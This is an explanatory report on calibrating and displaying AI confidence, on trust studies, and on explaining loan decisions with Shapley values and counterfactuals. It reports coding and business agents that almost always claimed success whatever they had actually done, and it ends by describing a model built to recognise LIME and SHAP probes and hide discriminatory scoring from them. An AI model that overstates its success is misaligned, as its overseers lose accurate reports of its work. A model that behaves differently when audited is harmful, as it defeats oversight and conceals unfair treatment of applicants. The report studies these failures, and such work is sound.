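Asking the same question several times catches some guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. A user who saw all three would have known not to believe any of them. But when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, which was fairly consistent but also wrong. Li and colleagues measured agreement across eight runs per task on two of their models. The confidence a model stated in a single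 run did better, except on one set of expert-level questions.

The fourth option is to train a second, smaller model to predict when the first will be right. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this for agents, using features such as how an agent's confidence changed over a task. Training examples are expensive because each requires a complete run of the agent and often a person to judge the result. The paper reports that its estimator also works on new kinds of task without retraining, which would reduce the need for new examples if the result holds elsewhere.

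### How well calibrated recent models are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Some questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25 per cent would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got 0.367, though it was among the newest. Within each company's generation of models, the larger ones did better.

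The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so this ranking doesn't reflect calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 per cent of the time. If it had stated 83 per cent confidence for every answer, it would have scored about 0.143 and easily beaten the random guesser, even though its confidence figures would have given no indication of which answers were more likely to be right.

Harder questions produced much worse figures. Scale Labs runs a leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. The measure resembles ECE but gives large gaps more weight. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the leaderboard of 1 May 2026, on which the four most accurate models were right 36 to 46 per cent of the time and had calibration errors of 38 to 51 per cent. One of them, Claude Opus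 4.7, had a calibration error of 47 per cent. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had been slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question in *ConfidenceBench*. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model with a good calibration score on one test will be as well calibrated on her own questions.

The documents developers have since published for newer models help little on this point. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model makes fewer factual errors than its predecessor in conversations where users had flagged a mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 counts right answers, wrong answers and refusals to answer. Neither set of results shows how often a model is right when it states 90 per cent confidence.

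Confidence is even harder to estimate on long tasks. All three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were badly overconfident about finished programming work: Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77 per cent of the time but succeeded 22 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61 per cent and managed 27. Asking the reviewing copy of Opus 4.5 to look for bugs before giving its estimate cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24, at about twice the price. Estimates made partway through were no better. Opus 4.5's confidence dropped as the work went on, but it dropped more on attempts that later succeeded (46 points) than on attempts that failed (38 points). *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a similar problem in business software, where an agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the job properly.

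Li and colleagues' research agents were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.85 once they had finished. This is possibly because a research agent often finds a page that confirms its answer, while Kaddour and colleagues did not let their reviewers run the code. Halfway through, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60. The agents' early confidence often concerned a line of search that they later dropped for another. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final figure and restarting the task if it is low.

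### Rescaling the figure

The cheapest correction is temperature scaling. The developer takes cases with known answers that it did not use in training, and records the raw score *z_i* that the model gives each possible answer. It then converts the scores into probabilities with this formula, in which *T* is the "temperature":

*p_i* = *e*^(*z_i*/*T*) / Σ *e*^(*z_j*/*T*)

Temperature scaling chooses the value of *T* that gives the true answers the highest probability overall, then divides all later scores by it. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) notes that networks tend to be overconfident without such a step. A *T* above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. The highest score stays the highest, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. The method became popular after *On Calibration of Modern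 Neural Networks* (2017) found that adjusting this one number often worked better than more complicated corrections.

A single temperature can't correct every confidence level. If the 200 answers in the worked example came from questions with two options, the best temperature would be about 2.4. This would lower 90 per cent to 71, which is nearly right, but it would also lower 60 per cent, which was already correct, to 54. The ECE would fall from 0.10 to about 0.035. The developer could instead replace the confidence figure in each bin with the share of answers in that bin that were right, which would make the figures correct for both groups. This doesn't require raw scores, so a deployer can do it with the percentages that a chatbot states. However, each bin needs enough cases to give a reliable share.

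### Why guessing pays

Rescaling a model's confidence figures leaves it just as prone to guess. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that developers have been unintentionally rewarding guesses.

They argue that a model learns to produce plausible text in the first stage of training, but that some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for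 "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50 per cent means a penalty of 1 point, and 90 per cent means 9. (For 75 per cent, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

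The argument about incentives is hard to fault, but the paper does not measure how much of the guessing those incentives cause. Developers also choose their own training rewards and don't have to copy a leaderboard's scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests that models also guess because the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, a preference that changing the benchmarks would not affect.

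One widely used benchmark already works much as Kalai and colleagues want. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a right answer, deducts a point for a wrong one and gives zero for declining. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and ended with a slightly lower net score, within the margin of error. According to the newsletter item *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 led the overall index but came 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. A model with more factual knowledge can therefore score higher under this system even if it often guesses. The one-point penalty also makes answering worthwhile whenever confidence exceeds 50 per cent, a threshold that would be far too low for a hospital.

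### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can build an incentive for accurate confidence figures into training. The model gives an answer and a confidence *c*, a grader marks the answer as right (*y* = 1) or wrong (*y* = 0), and the model receives a reward of 1 − (*c* − *y*)². Training adjusts the model to earn more reward. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)², which is highest when *c* equals *p*.

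Squaring the difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome *y* matters because the simpler reward 1 − |*c* − *y*| would push the model towards overconfidence in training. Under that reward, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time would earn 0.58 on average by stating 70 per cent confidence and 0.70 by stating 100 per cent.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) applied the squared reward to a small agent with 7 billion parameters, scoring the confidence it stated at every step against whether it eventually completed the task. On simulated household tasks, versions of this training cut the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent less successful. Separation improved less, with the AUROC over the first few steps rising by 0.05 to 0.10. The trained agent's confidence was lower from the start on tasks it would fail, but it was less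 useful for predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. These numbers may not carry over to much larger models, though *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also reports that calibration training moved most of a model's errors from high to low stated confidence.

### Declining to answer

A deployer with a calibrated confidence figure can set a threshold below which the system declines to answer and passes the case to a person. The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Kalai and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 75 per cent.

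With the original labels in the worked example, the system would answer the 100 questions marked "90 per cent" and decline the rest. It would get 70 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 70 − 3 × 30 = −20. Declining every question would have scored higher, and the system would do that with the corrected labels.

When separation is poor, declining to answer loses many right answers, even if the labels are correct. If the deployer sets the threshold at 65 per cent, the system answers only the first group, and its accuracy rises from 65 to 70 per cent. The deployer avoids 40 wrong answers but loses 60 right ones, and has to find somebody to handle 100 more cases.

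### Prediction sets

Instead of one answer with a percentage, a system can give a set of answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90 per cent of the time. The usual method, conformal prediction, works like this:

1. The developer takes cases with known answers that it did not use in training, for example 999 of them.
2. For each case, it computes an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true answer.
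3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as the cutoff. In general, for *n* cases and coverage of 1 − *α*, it takes number (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. For a new case, it includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the new case comes from the same population as the other 999, its true answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, which will produce larger sets. It assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that assumption fails if the new patients differ from the old ones.

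The guarantee also holds only on average. A triage tool that gave every patient the set "can wait" would exceed 90 per cent coverage and score well on overall accuracy. The company can avoid this by computing a separate cutoff using only urgent patients, so that the set includes "urgent" for at least 95 per cent of them. When the set contains both answers, the nurse makes her own assessment.

Confidence is harder to estimate for free text, because there is no complete list of possible answers. The developer has to generate candidates first, and the right answer may not be among them.

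### When patients, data or groups change

All these corrections rely on future cases resembling past ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reviews earlier research which found that accuracy and calibration both get worse when the data change. The data might change because a hospital starts using the triage tool during a flu epidemic, or replaces the form on which nurses record blood pressure. If the company updates the model, the old temperature may no longer suit it.

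A confidence figure can be right overall but wrong for one group from the first day. In the test, 99.3 per cent of the triage tool's "can wait" answers were right, so displaying that figure for every such patient would be calibrated overall. But for patients aged 75 or over, only 96.6 per cent of these answers were right, so the risk of a mistake was about five times as high as the displayed figure would suggest. The gap of under three points would barely affect the ECE, even if the company calculated it for older patients alone. When errors are rare and serious, the company should compare error rates between groups directly.

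To notice such problems, the hospital has to record each answer with its confidence, the model version, the patient's group and what eventually happened. It can then check each band of confidence every month. If the 90 per cent figure is accurate, between 84 and 96 of every 100 answers given at that confidence will usually be right, so 70 would be a clear warning. Problems in small groups take longer to detect. A hospital with 40 "can wait" answers a month for older patients would expect one or two mistakes in six months if 99.3 per cent were correct, and about eight if the error rate matched the one in the test.

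Outcomes are often missing, and not at random. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A patient whom the tool wrongly sends to the waiting room may go home and later turn up at another hospital. Doctors could review a random sample of "can wait" answers, including those that looked safe, to get an unbiased estimate of how often those answers are wrong.

While the hospital waits for outcomes, it can compare its patients' ages and symptoms with those in the company's test, and watch for changes in the average confidence. But steady confidence is weak reassurance, since a model can report equally high confidence for patients unlike any in its training data. If a group has too few cases to check, the hospital would do better to hide the confidence figure for that group for now, since Behzad and colleagues' results suggest that showing an inflated figure does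 more harm than showing none.

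## Showing confidence and context to the person who decides

A confidence figure can be correct and still mislead, because the reader may mistake what it measures. Suppose a clinic uses a program to screen people for a heart condition. The program flags 95 per cent of the people who have the condition (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). If the screen shows "95%" next to a flagged patient's name, his doctor may well conclude that he is almost certainly ill.

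### Correcting for the base rate

The flagged patient is probably well. Only 2 per cent of people at this clinic have the condition, a share known as the base rate. Among 1,000 people, 20 have it, and the program flags 19 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 who do not have it. Only 19 of the 117 flagged people are ill, so the display should show a 16 per cent chance of illness, not 95 per cent.

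The same program would need a different figure at another clinic:

| Share of people who have the condition | Flagged, per 1,000 | Flagged and ill | Figure to display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 117 | 19 | 16% |
| 10% | 185 | 95 | 51% |
| 30% | 355 | 285 | 80% |
| 50% | 525 | 475 | 90% |

A developer may test the program on equal numbers of ill and healthy people to get enough ill ones. In that test, 90 per cent of flags would be right. The clinic can adjust this figure for its own patients by using odds. Before screening, the odds that a patient has the condition are 2 to 98. The program is 9.5 times as likely to flag an ill person as a healthy one (0.95 ÷ 0.10), so a flag changes the odds to 19 to 98. This means that 19 in every 117 flagged patients, or about 16 per cent, have the condition.

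The confidence reported for a single answer needs the same correction. If the program gives one patient an 80 per cent chance of being ill, and that figure was calibrated on the half-and-half test, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying them by 2/98, the odds of illness at the clinic, reduces the probability to about 8 per cent. Both calculations assume that ill people at the clinic resemble those in the test. If the developer tested on severe cases and the clinic sees mild ones, the sensitivity will probably be lower too.

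The doctor shouldn't ignore a flag just because the figure is low. Whether to order a scan depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Scanning all 117 people would find 19 cases and put 98 healthy people through a scan they didn't need. That is worthwhile if missing a case does more than about five times as much harm as an unnecessary scan. A clinic that has settled this question can put its advice on the screen, so that each doctor doesn't have to work it out from a percentage.

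She also needs to know when the figure may not apply. The patient may be older than nearly everyone in the test, or his record may lack a measurement that the program uses. In the second case she can often supply what is missing. A usable display might read:

> This patient has been flagged, so consider a scan. At this clinic, about 16 of every 100 people flagged have the condition. This patient's record has no blood pressure reading, so take one and run the program again.

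### Numbers, words, ranges and highlighting

Many systems express confidence in words, which suit a chatbot and take no training to read. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people turned 14 phrases into probabilities, and on the whole they gave higher numbers to the more confident phrases. But small changes of wording can matter a good deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase:

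| Opening phrase | Share relying on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Few developers would expect "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" to differ by 32 percentage points. Some of the gap may be chance, since the percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. A developer that wants to express confidence in words would be wise to choose two or three phrases whose percentages are far apart and test them on its own users.

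A number expresses confidence more exactly than a phrase, but readers may not know what it is a percentage of. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85%". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A display can avoid most of this confusion by spelling out the claim, for example "Of 100 answers like this one, about 85 are right."

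Ranges suit estimated quantities, such as a wait of 40 to 70 minutes. For a yes-or-no answer, a range around the probability ("between 10 and 25 per cent") is mainly useful when the figure is based on few test cases. Highlighting suits long answers where only some statements are doubtful. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which highlighting the uncertain parts reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

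In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a drug. Some saw a high or low confidence label, some saw 85 or 30 per cent, and others saw sources, matching language or nothing extra. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated the high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and the low-confidence ones 3.62. The format made no significant difference to this gap, which is tiny given that the high-confidence answers were presented as almost three times as likely to be right. However, each participant saw only one answer and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to think about the stated confidence.

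### When to show it

A system can show its confidence with every answer or only when it is low. Showing it only when low keeps warnings rare enough to notice, but users may then treat an unmarked answer as safe. The system therefore has to flag most of its bad answers, which the programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could not do.

The system can also wait to show its answer until the user has recorded her own judgement. She can then compare the two, and the hospital has a record of whether the AI changed her mind for better or worse. But people may stick to their first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each one-point increase in participants' confidence in their own answer reduced the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76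 per cent of the time, yet participants were right only about 50 per cent of the time after seeing its answers. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better if they had seen the AI's answer first.

### Whether confidence improves decisions

A user may follow an AI's confident answers more often than its doubtful ones and still make no better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to judge from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more for a bonus that depended on accuracy. They first gave their own answer and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people.

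Workers who saw no confidence figure switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the figure switched much more often when it was above 80 per cent, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60. The figure had the same effect on workers who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer. But workers who saw the figure did not get significantly more cases right.

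Zhang and colleagues think this is because the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. On their own, the workers were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, and the AI did better at every level of confidence. The workers' own answers were usually no better than the AI's when its confidence was low, and they mostly agreed with it already when its confidence was high. There were only 36 workers on each side of the comparison, so the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

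A nurse who has no information beyond the triage tool's would have the same problem, because if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should follow even an answer given with 55 per cent confidence. The figure becomes useful when it prompts her to find out more, for example by examining the patient again.

A language model's fluent explanation can also hide its low confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers, who saw only the answers with ordinary explanations, scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made readers more confident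 but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the phrase matched the model's confidence. In those cases, the readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The readers, most of whom knew little about the subjects, also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their accuracy did not improve. Across these experiments, when readers rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on about 39 per cent of those questions.

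Expressions of doubt improved accuracy in an experiment where people could search the web. In September 2023, 404 American online workers answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some worked without AI. The rest saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal versions such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

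People who saw the AI's answers with no expression of doubt were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for people who had no AI. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, accuracy rose to 73 per cent. When it expressed doubt impersonally, accuracy rose to 68 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the phrases did not indicate which ones were wrong. First-person doubt raised the share of people who got the question right from 44 to 52 per cent when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92 to 89 per cent when the AI was right. The benefit presumably came from people checking for themselves. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34 per cent of the doubtful answers and 23 per cent of the others. A well-calibrated system would express doubt more often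 when it was wrong, and might do better.

### Evidence from professionals

Nearly all of this evidence comes from novices. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, only two used people with experience of the subject or of AI. None of the experiments described above studied doctors or nurses at work, so they cannot show whether a confidence display would make a triage nurse more accurate or only more likely to agree with the tool.

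The best recent evidence on skilled people comes from two trivia tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. In one part of the game, the human players on a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better with the AIs than people or AIs did alone, and in 5.5 per cent of cases they reached a right answer that neither the players nor the AIs had given at first.

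The confidence figures contributed little to this. When people and AIs disagreed, choosing by the AI's stated confidence would have been hardly better than chance. For example, when asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine, one AI said carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and the other said nitrogen, the right answer, with 87. Different people had built the two systems, and nothing ensured that 93 per cent meant the same from both. A hospital that buys tools from several companies will have the same problem unless it checks each tool's figures on its own patients.

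An AI's agreement with a team could mislead the players more than the confidence figures helped them. When one AI supported a team's wrong first answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5 per cent of the time. Strong teams were especially likely to make this mistake. Every team saw confidence figures, so Gor and colleagues could not measure how the players would have done without them.

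### What miscalibrated confidence does to its users

When a system is overconfident, its users follow too many wrong answers. Underconfidence is harmful too. In both experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), an underconfident AI improved people's accuracy less because they rejected more of its correct advice.

People can learn to correct for this if they find out quickly enough whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people played 50 rounds of a game in which an AI said which colour had more dots and how confident it was. The players then judged whether the AI was right. The numbers of dots were equal, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. After each round, players learned whether they had judged correctly.

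| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

Players accepted 62 per cent of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first and 19 per cent by the end. They had apparently learned that a stated confidence of 60 per cent from this AI was a bad sign. Reversed confidence was much harder to adapt to, and 44 per cent of the players who faced it never really did.

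Few workplaces offer such good conditions for learning. In the game, the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect player could have been right 97 per cent of the time. Real systems usually separate them far less well. A nurse may also wait days to learn whether a patient was urgent, or never find out. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or missing. Without feedback, users will probably keep taking the figures at face value, as the players did at the start.

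Users who discover a confident mistake may trust the system less. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right, trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The change in trust was more negative among people who had seen high confidence. Some of that difference may be because high confidence had raised their trust to begin with. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers might do better to err towards low confidence figures. That could protect a developer's reputation, but the experiments on underconfidence suggest that it would also lead users to reject good advice.

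### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers may still hesitate to show low confidence for fear of looking incompetent, a worry that statisticians share. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531. Participants read a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, alone or with an admission of uncertainty. Sometimes the admission was a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") and sometimes a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

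Across the online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and had no detectable effect on trust in its source. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in the source by 0.21. On the BBC site, readers who saw a range around the unemployment rate noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less. The results were similar for migration figures, a more contested subject. When Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people ranges for COVID-19 statistics, they also found at most a slight loss of trust in the number and none in the source (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*).

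These results favour numbers over words, though the comparison was somewhat unfair to words. A range tells readers how far off the statistic could be, while "somewhat higher or lower" sets no limit on the error they might imagine. More worryingly, doubling or halving the uncertainty barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was. They reacted much more to being told that the number was uncertain than to how uncertain it was. If users of AI do the same, a developer that reports a large margin of error will look almost as reliable as one that reports a small one.

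Averages can also hide opposite reactions to stated uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older research in which 25 to 49 per cent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Patients may react differently from newspaper readers. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* calls the evidence somewhat conflicting, and cites findings that uncertain information about health risks can reduce understanding and make its source less credible.

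The direct evidence on AI is limited but fairly reassuring. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79 per cent thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice. In their experiment, none of the confidence displays significantly changed initial trust compared with no display, although this result averages over high and low confidence figures.

In the medical experiment, doubt worded in the first person reduced people's willingness to use the AI from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal wording did not reduce it. Neither wording changed how capable or honest people thought the AI was. The lower willingness was justified, because this AI was wrong half the time and people did better without it. A developer that chose the wording to keep people willing to use the AI would have picked the impersonal version, even though the first-person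 version did more to improve their answers.

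## Giving reasons for a particular outcome

A confidence figure helps a loan officer decide how much to rely on a score, but an applicant the bank has refused wants to know why. The bank can explain how her data led to the refusal, or it can try to justify the refusal as correct and fair, but doing one does not accomplish the other.

### Explaining an outcome and justifying it

If a bank tells a loan applicant "You missed two payments", it may be explaining its decision accurately but justifying it poorly. The record could be wrong, or missed payments could be a bad guide to who repays at this bank. Conversely, if the bank showed only that its model predicts defaults well and treats men and women alike, the applicant would still not know what counted against her.

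*Transparency and Explainability*, a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counts both tasks as part of transparency. It lists six kinds of explanation: why the system produced the outcome, who is responsible, what data the system used, how the developers addressed fairness, how well the system performs, and what effects it may have. Only some of these concern the individual case, and different readers need different ones.

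| Reader | To understand the outcome | To judge whether it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant (person affected) | Which of her data counted, and what would have changed the result | A way to correct the data and have a person review the decision |
| Loan officer (user) | Which inputs moved the score most, and which relevant facts the model lacks | Evidence that the score works for applicants like this one |
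| Auditor | The model, the records of past decisions, and permission to rerun cases | Error rates by group, and the bank's grounds for its inputs and threshold |

To make a review possible in practice, the Alan Turing Institute recommends telling people whom to contact, how long it will take and what the reviewer will consider.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Suppose the bank calculates a score from two inputs and approves anyone who gets at least 1.0:

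Score = 0.05 × income in thousands of dollars − 0.6 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of $38,000 and two missed payments scores 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7, so the bank refuses her.

Feature attribution divides a prediction among its inputs. It needs a baseline, because an income of $38,000 is high or low only relative to something. If the average applicant earns $40,000 and has missed 0.5 payments, the average score is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7, and this applicant's score is 1.0 lower. Her income accounts for 0.05 × (38 − 40) = −0.1 of the difference, and her missed payments for −0.6 × (2 − 0.5) = −0.9. The bank can tell her that her missed payments lowered her score far more than her income did.

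The division is this easy only because the formula adds up separate effects. Suppose the bank also deducts 0.4 from anyone who earns less than $40,000 and has missed at least two payments. The applicant's score falls to 0.3, which is 1.4 below average, and it is no longer obvious which input should take the blame for the extra 0.4. One can start from the average applicant and change the inputs to hers one at a time, but the result depends on the order:

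| Order of changes | Effect of income | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Missed payments first | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Average of the two | −0.3 | −1.1 |

The last row gives the Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed this way of dividing the winnings of a group among its members. With *n* inputs, the value for input *i* is

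*φ_i* = Σ_*S* [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* runs through every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in it. *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline values. The second bracket is the effect of changing input *i* after those in *S*, and the first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which that happens. The results for all the inputs always add up to the full difference from the baseline score, in this case −0.3 − 1.1 = −1.4.

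The computation required grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 20 inputs has 2^20 sets of inputs, or more than a million, so most programs estimate the values from a sample of those sets.

### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. With the original formula, the applicant would have scored exactly 1.0 with an income of $44,000, or 1.3 with one fewer missed payment. Either change would have got her the loan.

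A program finds such changes by searching for the nearest case on the other side of the threshold. If *x* is the applicant's data and *f* is the model, the program looks for the *x*′ that makes the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) as small as possible while keeping *f*(*x*′) at 1.0 or above. Somebody has to define the distance, since a dollar and a missed payment have no common unit. A common choice is to divide each change by how much that input typically varies between applicants.

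Suppose the number of missed payments typically varies by 1 between customers. If incomes typically vary by $15,000, an extra $6,000 counts as a change of 0.4 and one fewer missed payment counts as a change of 1, so the program reports the smaller change, which is the income. At a bank whose customers' incomes vary by only $5,000, the extra $6,000 counts as 1.2, so the program reports the missed payment instead.

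The nearest change may also be impossible to make. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, although she could wait for it to drop off her record. The developer can exclude changes to fixed facts such as age from the explanation, but the bank may have recorded a fixed fact wrongly. If it has recorded another customer's missed payment as hers, the counterfactual about missed payments is the most valuable thing it can tell her, because correcting the mistake would get her the loan.

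Counterfactuals can also cover ranges. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that return a lower and an upper bound for each input instead of a single value. The bank could tell the applicant that, with one missed payment, any income of $32,000 or more would have been enough. She would then know that a small pay cut would not hurt her chances once the older missed payment no longer counts.

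### Why methods disagree about the same case

For this applicant, feature attribution traces most of the unfavourable outcome to missed payments, while a counterfactual search may report only income. Both results are correct, because attribution compares her with the average applicant and the search looks for the smallest change that would take her over the threshold. The extra deduction of 0.4 changes her attributions but not either counterfactual, because either change would also take her out of the group to which the deduction applies.

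Two attributions can also disagree because they use different baselines. Suppose the bank compares her with applicants who only just got a loan, who average $44,000 in income and two missed payments. Income then accounts for the whole shortfall of 0.3, and missed payments for none of it. The official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule on credit notices, allows either comparison, so two lenders with the same model could lawfully send her different reasons.

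Methods also differ in how they treat related inputs. If a bank's files contain both yearly and monthly income but its model uses only the yearly figure, a method that changes one input at a time will give all the credit to yearly income. A method that fills in unknown inputs with whatever usually accompanies the known ones will divide the credit equally between the two, since either figure can be worked out from the other. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses should prefer the first method. However, that method tests the model on applicants who cannot exist, such as a person who earns $60,000 a year and $2,000 a month, and the model's scores for them may be meaningless.

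Sampling also adds some random variation. A bank can reduce it by using more samples, but more computation can't determine which baseline or distance is right.

### How an explanation can hide the real reason

A lender that can choose among several true explanations can pick the least embarrassing one. Suppose a different bank uses the same formula but deducts 0.4 from everyone in a district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. An applicant there who earns $38,000 and has missed one payment scores 0.9 and gets no loan. Anywhere else she would have scored 1.3. The bank truthfully tells her that an income of $40,000 would have been enough, but she never learns that she was refused because of her address.

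A full attribution would have listed the district, so the bank might replace that input with one that sounds harmless, such as the shops where she uses her card. If people in that district mostly use certain shops, the scores will hardly change. The explanation would then accurately list the shops, even though they are a proxy for the real reason, the district.

A dishonest developer can also build a model that causes the explanation program to give false reasons. Attribution programs feed the model many altered cases, which often look artificial, and the developer can add a component that detects them. The model then scores real applicants by district and the artificial ones by income, so the program reports that income determines the score. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 against two of the most widely used attribution methods, LIME and SHAP.

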